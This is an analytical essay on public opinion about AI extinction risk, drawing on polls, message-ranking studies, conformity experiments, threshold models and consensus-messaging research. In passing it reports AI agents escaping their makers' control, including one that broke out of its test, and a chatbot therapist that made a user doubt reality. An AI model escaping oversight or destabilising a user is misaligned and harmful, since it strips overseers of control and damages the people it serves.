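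The firm reported no figures for the size of the change. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, for example by dropping a claim that AI was making people dumber and openly acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. So the incident may not explain all of the change. Still, it gave sceptics something they could check, though it didn't show that an AI agent could kill everybody.

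In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. People therefore don't always need to be persuaded that AI might cause a catastrophe before they support measures against one. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general.

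### What people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested how compelling people found different messages, but respondents did not estimate any probabilities. Each of the 1,063 American respondents saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18 with three on each of six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs did best, followed by children, and weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal. Inequality, mental health and extinction were the weakest themes, with extinction last.

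Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything highly, but it produces only a ranking. Even if all 18 messages moved people to act, some theme would have to finish last. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The poor result for extinction was more consistent across groups. Most ranked it last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

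A British experiment found something similar by a better method. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises a randomised trial in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for regulating AI.

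Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, so campaigners should be wary of assuming that either result holds elsewhere. Extinction came last in both, which is fairly good evidence that most people find it a weak reason to act, but not that they think it unlikely. Someone may think extinction quite possible and still sign a petition against a nearby data centre first, because they know how it will affect their electricity bill and whom to complain to.

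The petition is one of the few measures of action in this research, and signing one takes very little effort. The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since far more people will sign a petition than give up a day to march.

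Trippenbach and colleagues also used online searches to gauge interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the prominent statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots. Searches don't measure support for a policy, and the researchers acknowledge that search figures are volatile and respond to the news.

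A survey that followed up with its participants some months later to ask what they believed and what they had done would be more informative than any of these. It need not be expensive. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for experiments in Britain and the United States, estimated that recruiting participants would cost about $13,000.

### Two trends that seem to conflict

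Polls repeated over several years might show the combined effect of many arguments, but two accounts of the trend differ widely. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness has risen almost fivefold since 2022. The entrepreneur's essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey for its claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

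The Observatory asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. The question is open and doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt that answer. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

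But it doesn't measure belief or worry. Someone who lists AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, may think all three are extremely unlikely to kill everyone. The surveys also used only 300 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. With samples of that size, the rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, though the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. Prolific's users also probably spend more time online than most Americans, so "34% of the US public" is too strong. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 result for the Observatory, didn't think the 24% meant much by itself, because some people's answers were careless or contradicted one another, but had more faith in the upward trend.

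Rethink Priorities (2024) asked a nearly identical question in Britain and estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, 58% climate change, and 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Observatory found a higher figure for AI, 15%, in the United States that year. The two countries may differ, or the Observatory's participants may be unusually aware of AI.

The reported fall from 67% to 36% is much harder to trust. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, and a single survey can't show a two-year decline, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll that may have asked a different question. The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) doesn't mention this fall, and says that concern about AI is about to break into the mainstream. Four months later Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, wrote with colleagues that concern about losing control was "holding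 steady" at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's.

A different choice of wording or cut-off could easily produce a gap as large as the supposed fall. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that in the summer of 2025, 85% of Americans were at least "somewhat" concerned about this, 58% were at least "very" concerned, and 31% were "extremely" concerned. If one year's figure were the 58% and the next year's were the 31%, concern would seem to have nearly halved even if nobody's opinion had changed. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in March 2026, 52% of voters were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. That is a more alarming prospect than losing oversight, and the figure is still well above 36%.

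Surveys that keep their wording constant show no sign of a collapse either. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans worried more about AI's effect on their lives and society in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and 52% a year later, a difference that could be chance. Both questions cover everything from job losses to fake videos, so awareness of the extinction risk could have doubled while the answers barely changed.

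By September 2026, many people said they took the extreme danger seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. The same month, the polling company Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% called it moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. An average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

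Their views on policy were milder than those answers might suggest. Between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% wanted it to continue. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop its development completely, partly because they wanted to stay ahead of China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compares five national polls from that year and finds majorities of 55% to 77% for some version of that view. The polls worded the question differently, so the range doesn't show that support rose.

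Campaigners deserve little of the credit for the latest rise in awareness. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that the causes were faster progress in AI, a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control, and the resulting publicity. The dial tests also suggest that an incident can persuade people who were unmoved by a warning. Pew's latest survey ended in June 2026, before OpenAI's agent broke out of its test, so it can't show whether that summer's events made Americans in general more worried.

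## Dissenting alone, dissenting in company, and how a minority view spreads

Surveys let people give their estimates privately, usually to researchers they will never meet. Outside surveys, an AI researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone has to decide whether to tell colleagues, and a lawmaker who thinks the same has to decide whether to tell Parliament. Experiments on conformity have measured how much harder it is to disagree with a group alone than with one ally. Models of how behaviour spreads help explain why some minority views take over a group while others stall.

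### One student against a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch invited male college students to take part in what he called an experiment in visual judgement. Each student sat in a classroom with about eight others. The experimenter showed them a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. Everyone answered aloud in turn, and the student answered second to last. The others were secretly working with Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short.

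In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported an experiment in which students matched lines by length. The 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the rounds in which the group was wrong. About a quarter of them never gave in, and six gave in every time.

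Textbooks usually present this as evidence that people conform. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's view of human nature, points out that roughly two-thirds of the answers were independent. For someone choosing an audience, the differences between students matter more than the average. Students who resisted early usually kept resisting, even in a longer version in which the group gave 36 wrong answers. That fits Yudkowsky's guess that willingness to dissent is a lasting trait, though a session of judging lines can't show how someone will behave over years.

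Asch interviewed every student afterwards and described their reasons in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Some of those who held out were confident in their own judgement. Others came to believe that the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Among those who gave in, some quickly decided that they must be wrong, some didn't want to spoil the results, and others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. So both informational and normative influence affected the students. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how independent they are.

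Asch also varied how many people opposed the student. A single opponent had almost no effect. With two, students accepted the wrong answer 13.6% of the time, and with three, 31.8%. Adding more opponents, up to 15, made little difference.

### The effect of an ally

Asch then gave some students an ally who answered correctly. Their errors fell to a quarter of the usual rate, or about 9% of answers. The students felt warmly towards the ally but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

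The ally didn't have to be right to help. In one variation, the group chose a moderately wrong line and one person working with Asch chose an even worse one. Students then made errors only 9% of the time. A dissenter whose answer fell between the group's and the truth helped much less, reducing the group's effect by about a third.

By analogy with Asch's experiment, a researcher who publicly predicts doom within a year might make it easier for a colleague to say that the risk is 5%, even if the prediction is absurd. Yudkowsky's account of how strange early supporters give an idea a bad name suggests that the prediction would make it harder. The difference may be that nobody in Asch's classroom would have confused a student who gave the right answer with the person who gave the worst one, whereas people at work may treat anyone who worries about AI as if they too were predicting imminent doom.

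Students lost the benefit of an ally when the ally changed sides. In another variation, the ally answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 students were completely independent. The ally then began agreeing with the group, and the students' errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left for an appointment with the dean. If public warnings work the same way, an eminent scientist who signs one and later disowns it does more harm than one who signs it and says nothing more about it.

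Yudkowsky's essay on lonely dissent relied on these experiments, which he discussed in more detail in *Asch's Conformity Experiment*. He argued there that the students weren't simply treating other people's answers as evidence. If they had been, 15 people should have swayed them much more than three did, and one ally among several opponents should have made little difference. His point about the ally is good, but his point about numbers is weaker, because people who answer aloud in turn can copy one another. Many of the students who went along suspected that the others were following the first speaker, and someone who believes that has little reason to trust 15 people more than three.

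If students conformed partly to avoid standing out, they should have made fewer errors when they could write their answers down. Asch had 14 students arrive "late" and write their answers while the group spoke aloud. They were wrong on 12.5% of the critical rounds, about a third of the usual rate. All but one of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so even the written answers weren't fully private.

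### Later experiments, and questions of opinion

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments using Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in the studies that copied Asch's method most closely. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and was higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual.

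Some of their results complicate Asch's. They found no significant difference between experiments in which the group would learn a participant's answer and those in which it wouldn't. Only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers from the group, and these may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed, so the value of privacy remains uncertain. They also couldn't tell whether the pressure levels off at three opponents, because a model in which it keeps rising fitted the American results equally well. They included only experiments with unanimous groups, so they couldn't check the effect of an ally. Yudkowsky's essay credits them with a figure for that effect, but the evidence described here is from Asch's own experiments.

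In the American studies, people conformed less when the group consisted of outsiders. This suggests that a machine-learning researcher may feel little pressure to agree with people at a LessWrong meetup who seem like outsiders, but a good deal of pressure to agree with colleagues.

The effect hasn't disappeared. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying about half of the participants a Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced their error rate to 25%.

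Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. When the five people working with the researchers said yes, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the five said no. Over five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. Every participant heard the group's answer, so this gap combines pressure in both directions. A comparison with people who answered alone would probably show a smaller gap. The questions were also mild, and participants may rarely have thought about them. Franzen and Mader don't report asking participants again in private, so the participants may have changed only what they said.

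They also review an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, in which participants answered anonymously. Of 40 people who judged alone, 19% agreed that a society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened. Among 50 who thought that others agreed, 58% agreed. Fear of embarrassment can't easily explain such a large difference between anonymous answers, so some participants were probably treating the others' opinions as information.

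Another experiment they describe, by Robert Baron and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of judging a catastrophic risk. Ninety participants tried to identify or describe people they had seen, after hearing two others give wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate. On easy tasks the prize cut conformity by about half, but on difficult ones it made people conform more. Copying others is a sensible way to avoid a serious mistake when a question is too hard to answer alone. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is extremely hard to estimate, so people who begin to appreciate the stakes may at first rely even more on what everyone else thinks. The experiment was small, however, and other studies of payment have produced conflicting results.

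Discussion in a group can also change more minds than reading. In Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), 58 people gave their opinions on a local political issue. Of those who then read information against their own view, 8% changed their minds, compared with 38% of those who discussed the issue face to face in a group for 30 to 45 minutes. We can't attribute the whole difference to conformity, because people also heard arguments in the discussion, but the result is one more reason to doubt that a leaflet can replace a conversation.

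### Smoke in a waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied a situation in which the truth was less obvious. Participants were filling in questionnaires in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a wall vent. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 75% of participants who were alone reported the smoke. When two people working for the researchers sat in the room, glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, only 10% of participants reported it.

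Latané and Darley also put three ordinary participants in the room together, and somebody reported the smoke in 38% of these groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a person alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of the groups. People who didn't report the smoke tended to say they hadn't thought it was a fire. Each had looked at the others for signs of alarm and seen only people trying to look calm.

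Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can). He argued that a fire alarm matters more as permission to leave the building without looking foolish than as evidence of a fire. He thought no event would do the same for AI, so people waiting for one would wait too long. The one-sentence statement of 2023 was an attempt to provide some of that permission.

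In February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich applied the experiment to COVID-19. He thought people were failing to prepare because nobody around them was preparing, and he urged his readers to trust the evidence even if doing so made them look odd. Within weeks his advice looked sensible. But this is one case, and we remember it because the warning was right. Someone who reacted the same way to every alarming report of a new virus would have prepared for several epidemics that never reached them.

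Latané and Darley found a different reason for inaction when participants overheard a stranger having what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went to help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. They couldn't see the others, so nobody's calm expression had misled them, but they could assume that someone else would help. Similarly, a person convinced that AI is dangerous may still do nothing because they assume MIRI or the government is dealing with it.

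These laboratory results don't hold everywhere. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a large study of real street disputes in three countries, with results completely different from what the theory predicts. This may be partly because a street fight is harder to misinterpret than smoke from a vent. If so, the waiting room is the better comparison for a danger that people can easily explain away.

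### From a visible line to an invisible risk

The students in Asch's experiments could see the right answer, and an ally helped them say so. Since nobody can see in the same way whether AI will cause human extinction, an ally may greatly help someone who privately suspects that it might, but we have no reason to expect the same help for a typical reasoner who has no such suspicion. The experiments are good evidence for introducing worried people to one another, but much weaker evidence that company alone will make anyone worried.

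The researchers had also arranged for the other people in the room to be wrong or unresponsive. Outside an experiment, when everyone in a waiting room is calm, the building usually isn't on fire. And participants who doubted the others could have walked over to the vent to check, but nobody can check a warning about extinction that directly.

The personal risk of dissent differs too. Most of Asch's students risked only twenty minutes of awkwardness. At one of his three colleges, the group often included the student's acquaintances or friends, and Asch was surprised to find no clear difference between these students' errors and those of the others. But even they were disagreeing only about the length of a line. A researcher who warns colleagues about AI has to see them again the next day, and may be telling them that their own work is dangerous.

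In June 2022 one researcher described this cost in an online discussion of why conversations about general AI were spreading so slowly in machine learning. Early in their career, the researcher had worked at a large technology company's AI laboratory, where raising the subject was a faux pas, even at lunch. Doing so distracted people, implied that work they cared about was harmful, and made the speaker seem like a member of an unpopular online crowd. The researcher thought good arguments achieved little there, because most engineers learned which ethical problems were their responsibility from what their community rewarded and punished.

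That is one person's recollection, and the group wasn't working on anything close to general AI. It also describes a period before ChatGPT, the 2023 statement and the public warnings from AI company employees in 2026. By then a researcher who brought up extinction at lunch could cite the head of their own company, though that didn't necessarily make it safe to criticise the company.

### How one person can stop a cascade

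A single ally made a large difference to Asch's students, but other people may need ten allies or a hundred before they speak. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which considers choices, such as whether to join a strike or a riot, whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits to that person exceed the drawbacks, so someone with a threshold of zero will act alone.

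Granovetter's main example was a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 researchers deciding whether to say openly that AI could cause human extinction. Suppose one of them has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks.
2. One person has now spoken, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1.
3. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2.
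4. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of people who speak falls from 100 to 1. The position of the gap also matters. If we had instead changed the threshold of 50 to 51, the cascade would have stopped at 50 people.

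The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have spoken by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

At each step, the speakers are the people whose thresholds the previous total had reached. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because the current speakers are then too few to bring in anyone new.

The result can be just as sensitive in a group with a more natural mix of people. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25%. The cascade then stops at about 4% of the group if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 12 points, but almost everyone joins if it is 13. The average person is equally cautious in both cases, but the more varied group contains slightly more people who will speak early. Even a group in which everyone would speak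 after one other person had spoken would remain silent if nobody was willing to go first.

Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals think from what their group does. The members of a silent university department may be concerned but all waiting for one another to speak. When many people suddenly sign a statement, they may not have just heard a convincing argument, since some may have agreed for years.

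### From the top 1% to the top 5%

The threshold model shows when it would matter if better public relations extended interest from the top 1% to the top 5% in nonconformity, as Jonah S. hoped. Imagine a department of 100 people with these invented thresholds:

- One person will speak whatever the others do.
- Four will speak once one person has.
- Fifteen will speak once ten people have.
- Eighty will speak once thirty people have.

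If nothing is changed, the first person brings in the next four, and the process stops at five because the fifteen won't join until ten people have. The table gives the final total after various changes, each made separately.

| Change | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Better public relations make the four willing to speak first | 5 |
| An endorsement lowers the fifteen's threshold from 10 to 7 | 5 |
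| An endorsement lowers the fifteen's threshold from 10 to 5 | 20 |
| Four people who will speak first replace four of the eighty | 9 |
| Five people who will speak first replace five of the eighty | 25 |
| The fifteen agree to speak on the same day | 20 |

Better public relations make no lasting difference here, because the four would have followed the first person anyway. If the four had needed two others to speak first, the same improvement would have raised the total from one to five. A recruiter can't judge the value of better public relations without knowing who would have followed whom.

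Selecting people who are ready to dissent supplies the first speakers, and endorsement makes speaking seem less risky to those who come next. Either method can fail on its own if the number of dissenters stays below the threshold at which others will join. Four new dissenters leave the department one short of the ten that the fifteen require, so a recruiter who stopped there would probably conclude that selecting doesn't work. A moderately impressive endorsement alone would look equally useless. But if that endorsement lowered the threshold to seven, two new dissenters would be enough to bring in the fifteen.

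The last row of the table shows the effect of publishing signatures together. None of the fifteen is willing to be the sixth to speak, but by speaking at once they get past the gap without changing their thresholds.

The gaps are seldom visible in real campaigns. ControlAI's list of British supporters may have levelled off because of a gap, or only because the group's priorities changed. Nobody has measured lawmakers' or AI researchers' thresholds for speaking about extinction.

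The model also doesn't explain people's preferences, which Granovetter took as given. His simple version counts everyone equally, though a head of department may reassure a nervous colleague more than ten students could. It also assumes that each new speaker makes others more willing to speak, although off-putting early speakers could raise the fifteen's threshold from ten to twenty.

### A quarter of the group

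Theorists have disagreed about how large a determined minority must be to change a whole group's behaviour. Some computer simulations suggested 10%, while studies of women in corporate leadership suggested 30% or even 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, participants played in pairs, and both players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then moved on to new partners. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, but each group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for the researchers who used the same alternative name in every round.

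Minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% all failed, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was 25% or more, most of the others switched. The share was between 72% and 100% with minorities of 25% to 27%, and 100% with a minority of 31%. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other because of a single extra committed person.

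Centola and colleagues explained this with a model in which people choose whichever name most of their recent partners used. Suppose a participant remembers the last 12 partners. If 21% of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, there is about a 0.5% chance that seven or more of those 12 used the new name, which would lead the participant to switch. With a committed minority of 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, nearly three times as high. Each person who switches makes others more likely to meet the new name. When the committed minority is smaller, the few people who switch keep meeting people who use the old name and soon go back to it.

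Repeated contact matters because, although one person can pass on a fact such as the date of a meeting, people usually want confirmation before doing something demanding or risky. Granovetter noted that some people need to hear even a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to repeat it. In an experiment published in 2010, Centola invited people to join an online health forum and varied who was connected to whom. About 54% joined in networks where people's contacts were also connected to one another, so that a person might see several of them join, compared with 38% where the connections were random. Joining a health forum is respectable and takes little effort, so a belief that could embarrass someone at work may need even more reinforcement.

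On these results, a minority of 1% or 5% is far too small to change a convention if its members are spread evenly through the population, but it may be enough if they are concentrated in one part of it. Fifty outspoken people are 5% of a field of 1,000 researchers but 25% of a specialism of 200. A recruiter might therefore do better to find several worried people in one department than one in each of twenty. The drawback is that they may talk mostly to each other.

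### Why a name is not a belief

The researchers warned that 25% isn't a universal figure, partly because their model predicts a larger tipping point when people take more past experience into account. Real conventions also last for years, and people become attached to them. When the researchers added a bias towards the established name, the model predicted that a minority would need only slightly more members to win. But they didn't test this on people who cared about the name.

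The groups in the experiment mixed much more thoroughly than most workplaces do. According to the supplementary materials, anyone could meet anyone, so the committed minority reached everybody at the same rate. No newspaper reported on the dispute and no authority took a side. There was also no second committed minority defending the old name, whereas campaigners for AI regulation face well-funded opponents.

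A more serious difference is that neither name was correct. Participants earned money for matching, so switching was the right decision once enough others had switched. A person who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction should care about the evidence, because a popular answer can still be wrong. The experiment is therefore a better model of how social conventions change than of how beliefs do. It may help explain how extinction becomes an acceptable subject for a conference talk, since a speaker who raises it does depend on how others will react, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the audience will think extinction likely.

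The 25% also isn't comparable to polling figures. In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2026 survey, 34% of participants named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, well above the experiment's tipping point. But the committed minority in the experiment repeated the same name in every round, whatever the consequences for them. Most people who mention AI in a survey presumably don't bring it up with every colleague they meet.

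## Whether news of experts' or others' agreement makes a risk more credible

In Asch's classroom, the ally sat in the same row as the student, but most people who learn that scientists fear AI will only read about it in the news and never meet one of those scientists. A *consensus message* tells people what share of experts, or of the public, holds a view. Psychologists have tested such messages mostly on climate change, where the standard version says that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Climate change is an easy case for these messages because the scientists do agree and many people don't know it.

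### The gateway belief model

The usual explanation of how these messages work is the *gateway belief model*, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed. It has three stages:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate makes the person more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and more worried about it.
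3. Stronger belief and greater worry increase the person's support for public action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reports a national experiment whose results fitted all three stages. In this model, the message changes people's beliefs only by changing how much agreement they think there is, so it should do little for anyone who already knows about the 97%. *The gateway (mis)belief model* calls the rule of thumb people use at the second stage "consensus implies correctness". A homeowner uses the same rule when three plumbers recommend the same repair. Believing something because of a reported consensus is informational influence, except that the person reads about the group instead of being in it.

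### Results for climate change

Researchers report the results as effect sizes. An effect size is the average score of people who saw the message minus the average score of those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation. With an effect of 0.5, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 69% of those who didn't. With an effect of 0.1 the figure is 54%, and with no effect it is 50%.

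Two large studies give similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a single experiment with 10,527 people on six continents.

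| Outcome | Effect in the 43 experiments | Effect in the 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in what the scientists say | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | not reported | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | not reported | 0.02 |

People readily accept that scientists agree, but learning this changes their own beliefs much less. Someone can be told that 97% of climate scientists say humans are causing climate change and remain almost as doubtful as before, perhaps because they think the scientists are wrong or because they never based their opinion on what scientists think.

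The message could correct people's estimates most where they were furthest from the truth. Before seeing it, participants in the 27 countries underestimated the 97% agreement among climate scientists by an average of 12 percentage points, from 8 in Germany to 21 in China. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates more than others did, largely because they had started lower. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach people not already disposed to listen, though it concerns participants' beliefs about scientists' views rather than their own views. The samples were also unusual, because Većkalov and colleagues recruited whoever they could find online and 68% of the participants had a degree.

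Results also differ between topics. *When experts matter* tested several versions of a consensus message on 5,087 people in Spain. None changed beliefs about vaccines. Misperceptions about genetically modified food were especially common, and a message about scientific agreement made people more likely to think it safe.

Most of these experiments probably overstate the message's effect. Researchers often ask people to guess the level of agreement before telling them the real figure, as Većkalov and colleagues did. Someone who has just guessed 70% and then reads 97% knows how wrong they were. Newspaper readers aren't asked to guess first, and the effect on people's attitudes can disappear when researchers skip that question.

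### Whether the effect reaches policy

Researchers disagree about the third stage. Većkalov and colleagues, who included van der Linden, a proponent of the model, found that the message had no direct effect on support for public action. They concluded that a single message was not enough to change people's preferences on major policies. But *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which pools nine studies with 12,975 participants, finds that the message does increase support for public action.

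The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different calculations. One compares support among people who saw the message with support among people who didn't. The other estimates the message's effect on perceived agreement, the effect of perceived agreement on belief, and the effect of belief on support, then multiplies the three. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the message raises a person's estimate of agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived agreement adds 0.2 to belief, and that each standard deviation of belief adds 0.3 to support. The effect on support is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03. Researchers can often estimate the three effects well enough to be confident that their product isn't zero, even when an effect of 0.03 is too small to detect by comparing the two groups.

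An effect of 0.02 would have been too small for Većkalov and colleagues to detect reliably. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting one, and they had about 3,500. They called their own evidence against an effect on support weak. Their results were only about 1.6 times as likely if the message did nothing as if it had the small effect they had predicted.

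Multiplying the links can overstate the effect on policy support, because people are randomly assigned to see the message but not to become more worried. People who favour climate policy for other reasons, such as dislike of oil companies, may also say that they are more worried, and the calculation would then include support that worry didn't cause. The effect on policy support may be real, but if so, it's tiny. An effect of 0.02 would move the average person from the middle of the ranking to just under the 51st percentile.

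Experiments usually show a message once, while a campaign can repeat it. But the message worked less well on people who had seen it before, so the tenth repetition probably adds much less than the first. Repetition may also annoy people and provoke what psychologists call *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. Rode (2022) notes that one earlier study found that consensus messages reduced support for climate policy by provoking reactance, but that nobody knew whether this outweighed their benefits.

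### The argument from expert opinion about AI

Advocates often cite experts when they warn about AI. ControlAI's advisers, for example, gave lawmakers the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement. But in an AI Impacts poll, Americans estimated the risk before and after reading one of eleven arguments, and the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates.

A reader suggested in the comments that this happened because the experts' figure reassured many people. The argument told participants that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but the median participant had already said 11%, and the average was 24%. Suppose everyone moves a fifth of the way from their own answer towards 5%. Someone who began at 24% falls to about 20%, while someone at 1% rises only to 1.8%. The average falls even though everyone has moved towards the experts' figure,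 as the gateway model predicts they will.

The same reader suspected that people hadn't really meant their first answers. If so, they may have responded to the experts' figure by replacing a careless number with a more considered one, without becoming any less concerned. The result could also be due to chance, because so few people read each argument. AI Impacts published the responses, so anyone could check whether people who started below 5% raised their estimates and people who started above it lowered them.

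A larger poll suggests that the problem would affect any campaign that quoted a typical expert's estimate. For *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss surveyed 2,407 American adults days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. They estimated that half the population would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 15%, although the most common single answer was about 1%. They put the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers at 5 to 10%. A campaigner who quoted that range would give at least half the public a number lower than their own.

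Although the public's estimates are high, 68% of people in the same poll worried at most a little about harm from AI in their daily lives. The statement that 59% agreed with says the risk should be a global priority, and it mentions no probability that could lower anyone's estimate. That is a practical reason to report what experts want done instead of how likely they think the disaster is, unless the audience thinks it almost impossible.

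### Testing the endorsers themselves

None of this shows whether Hinton's name on a warning persuades anybody. Researchers would have to show different people the same claim under randomly assigned names to find out, and no published experiment appears to have done this with a claim about extinction. Elsey and Moss reported no test of different signatories.

The closest evidence comes from a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning that is mainly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't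 mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per passage, far too few to detect effects as small as those in the climate experiments. And because Russell and Aschenbrenner made different arguments in different styles, even a clearly larger effect from Russell's passage wouldn't have shown that his reputation was responsible.

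The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys have the same limitation. Their items included newspaper articles, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, and a video of Elon Musk. If people respond more to Hawking, it may be because they trust him more than Musk or because they prefer the CNN video.

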